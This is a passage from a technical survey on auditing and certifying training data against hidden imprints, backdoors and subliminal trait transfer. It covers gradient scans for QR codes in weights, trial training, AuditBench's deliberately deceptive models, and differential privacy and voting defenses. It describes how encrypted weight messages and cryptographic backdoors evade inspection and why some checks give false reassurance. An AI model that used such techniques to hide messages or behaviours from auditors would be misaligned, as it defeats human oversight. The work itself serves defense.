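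Hadley and Gultepe found no signal in the activations or gradients when the teachers had a system prompt, even though training on those teachers' lists changed the students' preferences. Finding no signal with this check is therefore poor evidence that a dataset is safe. Hadley and Gultepe add that they would probably have missed the signals they did find if they had not already had the correct vectors for comparison.

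The lists from prompted teachers do contain the information, since SALVE, the prompt search in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, can recover it. SALVE follows gradients for many steps, so a single average gradient at the starting point seems too crude to find the information. SALVE also recovered traits from lists mixed with unrelated data.

Turning the result into words is a separate problem. Several other methods used gradients to search directly for the prompt's words. Some improved the model's predictions, but their prompts were mostly gibberish, and none named the animal in 20 attempts.

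### When the auditor doesn't know the target

All the successful gradient scores above depended on a declared target. A picture of 441 black or white squares has 2⁴⁴¹ possible versions, too many for an auditor to test one by one.

An auditor who knows which weights to examine doesn't need to do this. The signs of the average gradient of the supplier's texts, taken at each of the 441 weights, should roughly predict the picture. Adding up the gradients takes about as much computing as training on the texts once. The main difficulty is that ordinary text also pushes every weight up or down, and any pattern of signs could be a message.

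In every 21 by 21 QR code, 203 of the 441 squares are the same. The rest hold the message, its error correction and two copies of the format field. An auditor could search for the fixed squares at all 38 million places in GPT-2's output layer where a patch of that size fits. If the signs were random, the chance of matching all 203 squares at a given place would be about 1 in 10⁶¹. Neighbouring weights tend to move together, so the true odds are different, but the search could allow for many wrong squares and still produce few false alarms. This is only a calculation, and the search would find only QR codes.

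The same approach works for a longer list of protected properties, such as refusing harmful requests, describing political parties fairly and not recommending particular companies. Once the auditor has the gradients, testing each extra property takes little computation. With 1,000 properties, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to 4.1, which the measured effect of a large dataset can easily exceed. The audit still covers only the properties that somebody thought to list.

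An auditor can also look for an unusually consistent push without specifying its direction. If 98,304 gradients of equal length pointed in unrelated directions, their average would be only about 0.3% as long as each one. If every gradient also had a cosine of 0.01 with the same hidden direction, the average would be about three times as long. All English text pushes a model in some of the same directions, so the auditor must first subtract the average gradient of a reference corpus. What remains may still come from an ordinary difference in style between the audited text and the reference corpus.

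Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, use a different property of the gradient that also needs no declared target. The gradient of the output layer is a matrix, which is a sum of simple patterns with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, known as singular values. GradSentry takes a corner of this matrix, finds its 16 strongest patterns and calculates

H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16, where pⱼ = σⱼ / Σ σ

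H is close to 0 if one pattern dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Examples with a high H count as suspicious. Zhao and colleagues tested this method on four question-and-answer datasets with four kinds of backdoor, and the method flagged every poisoned example. It took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a 7-billion-weight model.

GradSentry also flagged some clean examples. When the data contained no backdoor, it removed less than 1% of the examples in three datasets but 11% in the fourth, WebQA. Based on the paper's figures for WebQA with one kind of backdoor, about 44% of the flagged examples were clean.

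A more serious reason to doubt that this would expose a covert imprint is that GradSentry may have partly measured the length of the answers. Every backdoor in the main tests added the same invitation to click on a malicious link. Each token of an answer adds at most one pattern to the gradient, so a three-token answer can't have an H above 0.40, and adding a sentence raises this limit. The rephrased articles in the QR run had no such addition. H also stays the same if every number in the gradient changes sign, so it can't distinguish a push towards a picture from a push away from it.

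Other filters look for clusters of similar examples within a dataset. Zhao and colleagues found that two of these filters did badly once more than half of the examples were poisoned. In the QR run, the generator wrote every text, so an auditor would need text from another source for comparison.

Comparing suppliers provides such a reference, but the comparison's statistical power depends on the number of suppliers. If an auditor compares one suspect with 19 trusted suppliers, an honest suspect still has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest on any given property, and would score highest on about five properties out of 100. Collecting more text from each supplier doesn't solve this, because honest suppliers differ in subject and style however much they send. The comparison is fairer if all of them have rephrased the same articles.

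Egan and colleagues' method compares several datasets from one teacher. It also needs no declared target, but it can miss a trait that varies between datasets. They argue that this is mostly harmless because a student would not reliably acquire such a trait. That argument is reasonable for a general preference, but it does not hold for a picture or a secret response, which a supplier could put in just one dataset.

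### Deleting, repeating and rewriting flagged text

After ranking the texts, an auditor might simply delete the ones with the highest scores. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested whether this works. It used EK-FAC to rank training examples by their influence on abstention, a model's tendency to admit that a question has no reliable answer. It then took the top and bottom 2.5% of the ranking and retrained four models after deleting those examples, counting them twice, or replacing their answers.

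Deleting examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Replacing the answers worked much better. The models abstained more when the new answers declined to respond and less when the new answers tried to respond. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

They found a similar pattern when they tested OLMo2-7B on refusing harmful requests. The figures below are for examples that supported refusal, according to their influence scores.

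| Change to the selected examples | Score for refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.79 |
| Deleted | 0.78 |
| Counted twice | 0.78 |
| Answers replaced with refusals | 0.88 |
| Answers replaced with compliance | 0.33 |

The advantage over random selection was less clear here. Replacing the answers in random examples with compliant ones lowered the score almost as much, to 0.35, though the selected examples had a clearly larger effect on some other safety tests. The new refusals also made the model reject more harmless requests.

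An influence score applies only to the wording that was scored. Rewriting a text changes its gradient, and in the abstention experiment many examples went from a negative score to a positive one after rewriting. A reassuring score for an original article is therefore weak evidence about its paraphrase, and the auditor has to score the text that the model will train on. Examples near either end of the ranking are also worth checking closely, because replacing their answers tends to have the largest effect. The new answers in these experiments were openly different from the old ones, so the results don't show how large an effect a covert change of wording would have.

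Other evidence also suggests that deletion can do less than expected. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits that OLMo models pick up in fine-tuning, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. Deleting the examples most closely tied to a habit often changed little. A reader of their post disputed the result for bold type after a quick replication in which removing the bold formatting from the right examples did help. Reddy and colleagues did benefit from deletion, but they removed 20% of the data. An auditor who deletes suspicious texts therefore has to train a model on the rest to find out whether the effect is gone.

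## Trial training and inspection of the resulting weights

Gradient scores only predict how a dataset will change a model. To measure the change, an auditor can train disposable copies of the target model on the suspect data. Any training changes a model, so the auditor also trains copies on a reference corpus and compares the weights and behaviour of the two groups.

### Copies, controls and seeds

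Masud and Shefa's quantisation study made a small comparison of this kind. Their panda-loving teacher and their neutral one continued the same 30,000 number lists. They then trained two students per teacher on 7,500 of its answers, with identical settings but different random seeds. The panda-loving teacher's students named the panda 53% and 56% of the time, while the neutral teacher's students averaged 17%.

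With only two copies on each side, both suspect copies would rank above both controls one time in six even if the data made no difference. A complete separation like this would happen by chance one time in 70 with four copies on each side, and one time in 252 with five. Ranks don't reflect the size of the gap, though, and a gap of more than 35 points between the sides, when students on the same side differ by less than 3, is much stronger evidence than one in six suggests.

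Varying the seed shows only how much the results vary when the data stay the same. Both controls in this example learned from the same neutral sample, but two datasets with no hidden information can also change a model's weights in different directions. An auditor who has several reference corpora should therefore train each control on a different one. Training ten copies takes ten times as much compute as training one, which may be practical for fine-tuning but rarely is for pretraining.

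### What the trial has to match

A trial can miss an imprint if it differs from the real training run. A picture in the output layer consists of changes to particular weights, so the disposable copy needs the same starting weights as the target model. The trial also has to train the output layer, which LoRA add-ons on the internal layers would leave unchanged.

The optimizer matters too, because Thrush and colleagues got their pictures only with Adam. A trial with SGD might therefore miss information that the same data would write into a model trained with Adam. The learning rate and number of steps also need to be close to those of the real run, because a preference that transfers from half a million number lists may not show up after a short trial on a few thousand.

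Low numerical precision during training can also hide an imprint. When Madl left a teacher's favourite word out of the loss and trained in full 32-bit precision, the word's probability still rose to 0.51 in a Pythia student and 0.79 in a Qwen student. When Madl stored the weights in bfloat16 throughout training, the probability reached only 0.04 and 0.16, respectively. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, as trainers usually do, left the effect intact. An auditor who runs the trial entirely in bfloat16 to save money could therefore greatly underestimate the imprint that an ordinary run would produce.

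The real run may mix the suspect text with a large amount of other data, which weakens many imprints. It makes sense to run a trial on the suspect text alone first, because it is more sensitive, and then one on the real mixture to find out whether any effect would reach the finished model. Tests of behaviour should use the same system prompt and numerical precision as the deployed model, since earlier experiments found that either can change how strongly a preference appears.

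### Testing for a known pattern

If the auditor suspects a particular picture at a particular place, the test is simple: count how many of the weight changes have the sign that the picture requires. If m of n signs match, the number of standard deviations above chance is

z = (m − n/2) / (√n / 2)

For the 441 squares of the QR code, chance would give about 220.5 matches, with a standard deviation of 10.5. If 265 squares (60%) match, then z = 44.5 / 10.5 = 4.2. Independent coin tosses would match at least that many squares about once in 70,000 tries. A QR code with 40% of its squares wrong is far too damaged to scan, so the test can detect an imprint even when the code is unreadable.

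But weights in the same row or column tend to move together, so their signs are not independent. If the 441 weights carry only as much information as 110 independent ones, 60% agreement is just 2.1 standard deviations above chance, and agreement at least that high would occur by chance about once in 56 tries.

The control copies solve much of this problem because they show how well the picture matches the changes that ordinary text produces. A 60% match stands out if ten controls match the picture on 47 to 53% of the squares, but not if some of them reach 58%.

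Combining several suspect copies can also help. If each of five copies has an independent 60% chance of getting a square right, a majority vote gets 68% right, which is 7.7 standard deviations above chance. The real gain will be smaller, because copies trained on the same texts from the same starting weights share many of their errors.

### Scanning for a QR code

An auditor who doesn't know the message or its location can still search for a QR code by looking for its fixed squares. This search works on summed gradients and also on the weight changes, which have the advantage of including the effects of the optimizer and all the training steps.

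Every QR code has the same square mark in three of its corners. Each mark is seven squares by seven, so the three marks give 147 known squares. Checking them at all 38 million possible places in GPT-2's output layer takes about 5.5 billion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

If the signs were independent, there would be less than a 1% chance of finding any place where at least 111 of the 147 squares matched. The scan can therefore tolerate 36 wrong squares, about a quarter of the total. Also searching for rotated and colour-reversed codes raises the threshold only to 113. However, the marks contain solid blocks, which are easier to match by accident where neighbouring weights move together. An auditor should run the same scan on the control copies and be suspicious only of scores well above the highest control score.

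### Messages that look random

The scan depends on the known structure of a QR code, which encryption removes. In the simplest scheme, the sender and the receiver share a key of 441 random signs, and the sender multiplies each sign in the picture by the matching sign in the key. Each product is equally likely to be +1 or −1, whatever the picture was, so the corner marks disappear. Without the key, the result is equally consistent with every possible picture.

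Someone with the key can multiply by it again to recover the picture, after which the ordinary sign test works. It is therefore worth keeping the weights of the trial copies in case a key is found later.

An encrypted patch might also look too random. Suppose that in ordinary training, 60% of vertically adjacent weights move in the same direction. In an encrypted patch, only about half of the 420 pairs would do so, about four standard deviations below the expected number. That would be notable at a place the auditor already suspected, but in a search of 38 million places, many ordinary patches would deviate that far by chance.

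Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are hidden in a much stronger sense. They call a backdoor undetectable if no test that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it make tiny changes to any application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it.

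A company can put a backdoor in any classifier by adding a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the key can produce. The model changes its answer when the check succeeds. An auditor who can only query the model has practically no chance of finding even one input that reveals the backdoor. The backdoor can also survive further training.

Another construction stays hidden even from an auditor who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies to two simple kinds of model that rely on randomly chosen features. The company trains on the correct data with the correct algorithm, but draws the random numbers from a distribution that contains a hidden pattern. To distinguish these numbers from honestly drawn ones, the auditor would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in practice.

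Both proofs rest on such assumptions, and in both the attacker controls the training or its randomness. A supplier of text controls neither, and in a trial run the auditor controls both. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable to someone with the weights. Their results show that inspection can't guarantee that a model trained by somebody else is clean, but not that training text alone could plant a backdoor of this kind.

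### Changes outside the output layer

A search of the output layer can also fail because the imprint is elsewhere. Masud and Shefa never trained the output layer of their students, so comparing that layer before and after training would have shown no change, even though the students had acquired a strong preference for pandas. Madl likewise found that a teacher's favourite word reached a probability of 0.54 in a student whose output layer could not change.

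The unchanged output layer still helps to express the preference. When Masud and Shefa rounded only that layer to 3 bits, the students' rate of naming pandas fell to 41–42%, while the controls stayed at about 17%. Training had changed the vectors that enter the output layer, which then turned them into the word "panda".

A list of millions of weight changes across a model's layers doesn't reveal what the model has learned. An auditor can look for this by comparing the model's internal activity before and after training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through both versions of a model and averaged the difference in activity at each of the first five tokens. They converted these averages into lists of related words, and also added the averages to the trained model's activity while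 it answered unrelated requests. When they did this with a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a line about cat coffee.

The test covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An agent based on GPT-5 received the results, could send five prompts to both versions of each model, and had to say what the training had been for. It identified the general purpose for 91% of the models. A similar agent that could send 50 prompts but did not have the results identified it for 39%.

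Only one of the 33 models had acquired its trait through subliminal learning, so the 91% mostly reflects models whose training data openly concerned the subject. The traces also weakened substantially when Minder and colleagues added a tenth as much ordinary web text to data that taught false facts, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5. The models could still learn the false facts, though Llama learned them less well. This is a good reason to run at least one trial on undiluted data.

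In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an add-on that makes a model describe its own changes. They created 4,760 versions of a model, each with a favourite topic that it mentioned only when a message began with a secret code. They used 4,660 versions to train the add-on to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?", then attached it to the remaining 100. For two of the models they used, the answers averaged about 4.8 out of 5, compared with 1.2 or less without the add-on. The add-on also worked when the secret code was an invisible character, which it had not encountered in training.

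Goel and colleagues also trained a separate add-on to report the secret codes themselves, but it got none of the 100 right for any of five models. They suggest that a model may be able to produce a hidden response without knowing which input would trigger it. Add-ons trained on favourite topics were also nearly useless for describing models trained on news stories, and vice versa. An auditor would therefore need thousands of example models with roughly the right kind of imprint.

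### Auditing agents

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools for finding hidden behaviour in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests, or hiding messages in text that it believes will become training data. Training also made every version less likely to admit to its behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each tool, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

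| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuing raw text without the chat format | About 35% |
| The same, with another model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus making the target write the user's messages, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus writing the start of the target's answer, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated auditor called Petri | 30.9% |
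| Chat, plus a steering vector meant to make the target honest | 22.3% |

The varied prompts made a large difference because the agent made poor use of the simpler tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could continue raw text, it never did. Some tools also misled the agent. For example, the steering vector often made models confess to faults they did not have. Tools that examine the target's internal activity helped with some models, but the best prompting tools did better. A stronger agent might use all of these tools better.

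The training method affected the agent's success as much as the tool did. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with models trained on documents describing the behaviour and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with models trained on example conversations and given the stronger kind. With those models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

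An auditor running a trial may have an easier task than the one in *AuditBench*. The auditor can compare the trained copy with the model from before training and with several controls, which none of the tools in *AuditBench* does. The trial copy also has not been trained to avoid confessing, unless the suspect data include such training. But the training data in *AuditBench* openly describe or demonstrate the behaviours, so the benchmark does not test how well these tools find a behaviour learned from text that never mentions it.

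### Which checks work for which traits

Madl compared several checks on student models that had learned hidden traits from a teacher's probabilities, and found that whether a check worked depended on how the trait passed to the student, which Madl calls the location of the channel.

| Trait | Check before training | Check after training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits, carried by the internal layers of a small network | Predicts the amount of transfer well | Not needed, since a test of digits shows it |
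| A favourite word, expressed through similar rows of the output layer | Can be falsely reassuring | A scan for unusually likely words finds it |
| Flattery or a backdoor, carried by the internal layers of a language model | Gives only a weak signal | A scan shows that something changed, but not what |

The check before training measures whether the student's first step points in the direction the teacher's weights moved when it acquired the trait. In the digit network, the result correlated at 0.95 with how well the trait transferred. In Pythia, students that started from a separately trained version of the model acquired the favourite word at least as strongly as students that started from the teacher's own base model, even though they scored only 0.07 on the check and the others scored 0.29. The check also requires the teacher's weights, which a supplier may not provide.

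The scan after training is a form of trial training with controls. Madl trained 30 students without a trait and recorded how likely each word was after neutral prompts. The scan then picked out the word whose probability in a suspect student was most unusual compared with these controls. A randomly chosen student from the 60 with a favourite word scored higher than a randomly chosen clean student 99.9% of the time. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate was 6.7%. The scan worked even when the word's probability was only about 0.0002, and the auditor didn't have to guess the word.

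Sycophancy was harder to identify. The scan flagged the students, but editing the output-layer rows for the words it picked out did not reduce the behaviour. An auditor could still have found the sycophancy by asking the students about true and false claims, as Madl did to measure it, but would have had to think of testing for it without help from the scan.

A backdoor leaves the auditor with less to test. Madl taught a teacher to refuse harmless requests marked as restricted unless they included a secret trigger, and the rule passed almost completely to its students. The scan flagged one of these students only because a word associated with compliance had become more likely. Madl then searched for a prompt that would make the students comply without the trigger. In Gemma, this worked less well on the backdoored student than on clean students, so the backdoored one appeared safer. In Qwen,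 the result was within the normal range for clean students. In this case, the training prompts still contained the trigger, so someone reading them could have noticed it even though these checks of the finished model missed it.

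## Guarantees that limit the effect of data

A trainer can limit in advance how much the data can affect the model, without recognising a suspect text or guessing its aim. Such a limit holds even for backdoors that no inspection of the model could find, provided they came in through the data. But it depends on the training method and usually on how many of the texts a supplier controls.

### How far the weights can move

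Many trainers clip gradients. If a batch's gradient is longer than a chosen length C, they scale it down to C. One step of SGD then moves the weights by at most ηC, so over T steps

distance moved ≤ η × T × C

whatever the data contain. With the QR run's learning rate of 0.000005, its 96 steps and C = 1, the limit is 0.00048. Clipping costs almost nothing, and the formula requires no assumption about who wrote the texts.

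The formula fails for Adam, which rescales the gradients after clipping. Each weight can still move by about η per step, so GPT-2's 124 million weights together could move a distance of about 5.3, roughly 11,000 times as far as the formula allows. A trainer who uses Adam would have to clip the steps rather than the gradients.

Even a very small movement can encode a message, because the QR code depends only on signs. If SGD's whole movement of 0.00048 went into the code's 441 weights, each would move by about 0.000023. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.13 are only about 0.000000015 apart, so the stored weights would still show which way each one had moved. A limit strict enough to prevent this would allow almost no learning. Releasing the weights only in bfloat16 would help more, since moving a weight of that size by 0.000023 would change its rounded value only about one time in 43.

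To limit behaviour, the trainer also needs to know how steeply it depends on the weights. If the log-probability of a secret response rises by at most G per unit of distance the weights move, training can raise it by at most G × η × T × C. With G = 1,000, this limit is 0.48, so training could make the response at most about 1.6 times as likely. But G has to hold for every setting of the weights that training could reach, and a useful value is very hard to prove for a large language model.

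### How a few texts affect the rest

The movement limit applies to all the data together. A trainer who trusts most of the data would rather have a limit on the effect of a few bad texts, but such a limit is surprisingly hard to prove.

Suppose the trainer clips each example's gradient to a norm of at most C before averaging over a batch of B examples, and a supplier has replaced k examples in every batch. Each replacement can at most reverse a gradient of norm C, which changes it by 2C. The replacements can therefore change each step by at most 2ηkC/B, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, C = 1, B = 1,000 and k = 1, that is 0.00002 per step, or 0.002 over 100 steps.

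However, this counts only the direct effect. Once the weights differ from what they would have been, the clean examples have different gradients too. If a gradient can change by at most L for each unit that the weights move, the distance d between the altered model and the clean one obeys

d after the step ≤ (1 + ηL) × d before it + 2ηkC/B

With L = 10, each step can enlarge the existing difference by 10%, and the limit after 100 steps is about 2.8 instead of 0.002. This adds nothing, because the movement limit already shows that the two models can't be more than 2 apart. Real training may well shrink the differences, but the proof has to cover the worst case.

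### Differential privacy

Differential privacy avoids this problem by adding random noise. Researchers developed it to stop models from revealing personal data, but it also limits how much any one example can change a model. In the usual method, the trainer clips each example's gradient and adds noise to the sum before every step. The noise hides most of one example's effect before later steps can build on it.

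Let M be the training procedure, including its noise, and let A and B be any two datasets that differ in one example. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(B) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee, and δ (delta) allows for a small probability of failure. According to *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), the clipping length, the amount of noise, the number of steps and the batch size together determine which values of ε and δ a trainer can claim. The guarantee also holds with Adam, because Adam uses only the noisy gradients.

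S can be any set of models, such as all those that give a secret response or all those with a certain QR code in the output layer, so the guarantee covers weights as well as behaviour. It also covers very small changes to the weights. If a text's push on a weight is a tenth as large as the noise, the weight moves in the intended direction only about 54% of the time.

But the protection weakens quickly as the number of altered examples grows. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, apply the definition once for each altered example. With δ = 0, changing k examples can multiply a probability by up to e^(kε):

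| Altered examples | Largest ratio with ε = 1 | Largest ratio with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2.7 |
| 250 | 4 × 10¹⁰⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

Suppose a clean model would give a secret response once in a million tries. With ε = 1, ten altered examples could raise that to 2.2%. With 14, the guarantee's upper limit exceeds 100%, so it offers no protection against the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor in pretraining. To keep those documents from raising the probability by more than a factor of 2.7, ε would have to be 0.004. If the trainer splits a long document into several examples, each one counts separately.

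The allowance for failure grows too. In the formula of Ma and colleagues, k altered examples turn δ into

δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this reaches 1 at 24 examples, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability of the response, however unlikely it was to begin with.

Differential privacy may protect a model better in practice than these formulas suggest. Ma and colleagues successfully attacked small differentially private models once they had altered enough examples, but the attacks did less damage than the theory allows. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) also describes the theoretical bound as loose. It reports that in earlier work, noisy training gave some protection against particular poisoning attacks but did not look promising against backdoors.

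The noise also hides some of the useful information in legitimate examples, so a private model usually learns less from the same data. Private training is still possible at a moderate scale. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a language model with a billion weights whose entire pretraining was differentially private. The paper warns that adding noise only during fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data without a guarantee.

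### Separate models that vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of a few documents without adding noise. The trainer divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote on every answer. The trainer assigns each document to a part by a fixed calculation on its content, so adding or removing a document changes only one part and at most one vote.

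If n₁ models vote for the winning answer and n₂ for the runner-up, the result can withstand

(n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down

added or removed documents. With 50 models and a vote of 38 to 12, that is 13. (It is 12 if the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up.)

A rewritten document counts as two changes, because the old version disappears from one part of the training data and the new one may end up in another. The same vote therefore withstands only six rewritten documents. If the trainer instead assigns documents to parts by something the supplier can't change, such as the source article's number, each rewrite affects only one model and the vote withstands 13 rewritten documents.

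The proof assumes that a single document can completely control its model's vote, so the guarantee holds whatever the document contains. It requires only that training on the same part of the data always gives the same model, which Levine and Feizi ensured by sorting the examples and fixing the random seeds. On handwritten digits, the predictions for at least half of the test images were guaranteed to stay the same even if more than 500 training images were added or removed. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, the figure was only nine.

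Voting takes a lot of compute because every model has to run for every answer, and each model learns from only a fraction of the data. A vote among 50 models can withstand at most 25 changes to the training data. A guarantee against 250 documents would need at least 500 models, each pretrained on a five-hundredth of the corpus. Fewer models might be enough in practice. If 250 backdoor documents were spread over 50 models, each model would get about five, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 documents were too few for their backdoor.

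*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on how much poisoned data any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, there may be little room for further improvement, because voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided that its models learn as much as possible from their data.

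*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against triggers in a user's prompt, as long as the trigger would not work on a model trained on clean data. But voting protects only the answers. Twelve of the 50 models could have a complete QR code in their output layers and be outvoted every time, and anyone with their weights could still read the code.

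### Votes on generated text

A chatbot writes its reply one token at a time, and changing one token changes the context for all the later ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore have all the models vote on each token before any of them continues. The guarantee for a whole passage is the weakest guarantee among its tokens.

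They also distinguish between changing a reply in any way and producing a particular harmful one. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request, with 10 votes for "Sorry", 8 for "I" and 2 for "Sure". Switching two votes from "Sorry" to "I" changes the reply, perhaps harmlessly. To make "Sure" win outright, an attacker has to switch six votes, four from "Sorry" and two from "I", leaving 6 for "Sorry", 6 for "I" and 8 for "Sure". Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates the smallest number of switches needed to produce a chosen word or phrase.

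In their largest test, they divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B on each. In the median test case, somebody would have to add or remove at least 249 examples to make the models call a different valid tool. The maximum is 250, so the models must have voted almost unanimously. Yet they chose the right tool only 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning, so a strong guarantee doesn't mean that an answer is correct. On a single graphics chip, a reply took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, although running the models in parallel would remove the delay. All 500 copies also came from the same pretrained model, so they could all contain an imprint from pretraining.

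The guarantees for ordinary chat were much weaker. With 20 models trained on preference data and a simple vote, one changed example could not affect about the first six tokens of an average reply. With nine changed examples, the guarantee covered less than one token. The guarantee against a particular harmful reply covered 20 to 25 tokens with one changed example and 8 or 9 with nine.

When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, their attack succeeded at most 49% of the time against a single model and at most 6% of the time against the 20 voting models. The theorem guaranteed nothing in this test, because so much poisoned data would almost certainly reach every part.

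### Calculating every model the data could produce

Another approach keeps a single model and its usual training, but calculates a range for each weight that contains every value the weight could reach. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) update these ranges at every step, assuming that a supplier can tamper with up to n examples in each batch. For each weight, they calculate the highest and lowest possible average gradient, allowing for tampering in the current batch and the effects of earlier tampering. If the supplier can replace examples with anything, training must also clip each example's gradient, because one example could otherwise move a weight any distance.

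Take a model with one weight, which starts at 0, and a batch of four examples with gradients of 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. The trainer clips gradients at 0.5 and uses a learning rate of 0.1. Without tampering, the average gradient is zero and the weight stays where it is. A supplier who can replace one example gets the highest average by replacing −0.2 with 0.5:

(0.2 + 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.175

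The lowest average is −0.175, so after one step the weight lies between −0.0175 and 0.0175.

Now suppose that each clean gradient rises by 2 for each unit that the weight rises. If the supplier pushes the weight up, its gradients also rise and pull it back down. Two steps of the worst possible tampering can raise the weight to at most 0.0324, but the method gives a maximum of 0.0376 because it combines the highest weight in the range with the gradients of the lowest weight. This error builds up over 50 steps. The weight can never get further than 0.117 from zero, but the calculated range extends to about 2.33 on either side, which is only slightly tighter than the movement limit of 2.5.

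Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on these four tasks:

| Task | What they trained | Ordinary time per step (seconds) | Time with ranges (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | A network with one hidden layer of 50 units | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Handwritten digits | A classifier using 32 summary features | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Retinal scans | The last part of a small image network | 0.10 | 0.96 |
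| Steering a car | The last layers of an image network | 42 | 53 |

For the retinal scans, each batch of 6,000 included 3,000 images of a new disease. When about 600 of them could have wrong labels, the guaranteed accuracy fell to the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. On handwritten digits, the guarantees were never stronger than those from voting, although voting needed 3,000 models.

None of this has been done on a model close to GPT-2's size. The ranges widen rapidly with the number of layers, and Sosnin and colleagues often needed larger batches or shorter training than usual to get useful results. The ranges are also especially loose for the standard loss when there are more than two possible answers, and GPT-2 has 50,257. Even if the method worked for GPT-2, it could show whether a weight increased or decreased only if the whole range lay on one side of the starting value.

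Later methods give much narrower ranges, but only for tiny models. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) calculates the exact range after each step. In the example with one weight, this would give the correct limit of 0.117. On a simple task with two classes of points, where every coordinate in the training data could change by up to 0.01, it guaranteed 81% accuracy, compared with 69% and 72% for two earlier methods. However, it has to solve two optimisation problems for every weight at every step, which would mean about 24 billion problems for GPT-2 over the 96 steps of the QR run.

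*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) treated a whole training run as one optimisation problem. For a model with ten weights and one wrong label among 128 examples, this reduced the total width of the ranges from 340 to 15, but took 54 minutes instead of two seconds.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, also include the test of the trained model in the optimization problem. The solution is the worst possible attack, so the guarantee is exact. With a simple linear model and 100 training examples, they could prove within an hour that they had found the worst attack for up to five wrong labels, but not six. Earlier methods could not guarantee any accuracy on the small datasets in these tests.

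### When one supplier wrote everything

Differential privacy, voting and calculated ranges are useful when most of the data is clean, but in the QR run, one generator wrote all 98,304 texts.

If a trainer divided those texts among 50 models, each would get almost 2,000 texts from the same generator. Number lists from a teacher with a hidden preference for one animal, divided the same way, could give all 50 models that preference, and they might vote 50 to 0 for that animal. The formula would then guarantee that adding two dozen clean documents could not change the answer.

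If a supplier can replace every example in a batch, the calculated ranges are no tighter than the movement limit. The average gradient can then be anything up to the clipping length, so the range for each weight grows at every step by that length times the learning rate. This limit still holds, but it leaves plenty of room to store a picture in the weights.

Differential privacy could in principle rule out the QR code, but only by preventing almost all learning. A message of b bits has 2^b possible versions, so at least one of them would appear in a clean model with a probability of no more than 1 in 2^b. With δ = 0, a supplier who wants to be able to write any version reliably therefore has to control at least about

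b × ln 2 / ε

texts. For the 152 bits that the QR code can hold and ε = 1, that is only 106 texts. To rule out the message when a supplier controls all 98,304, the trainer would need an ε below about 0.001. But the same limit applies to honest information, so the model could learn no more than about 152 bits from the entire corpus.

A guarantee can still hold when the supplier can alter every example, if each alteration is small. Sosnin and colleagues got useful bounds on the electricity data in this case because they assumed that each number could change only slightly. Applying this to paraphrased articles would require trusted originals and a measure of how much each paraphrase could change the gradients, not just a count of the changed words.

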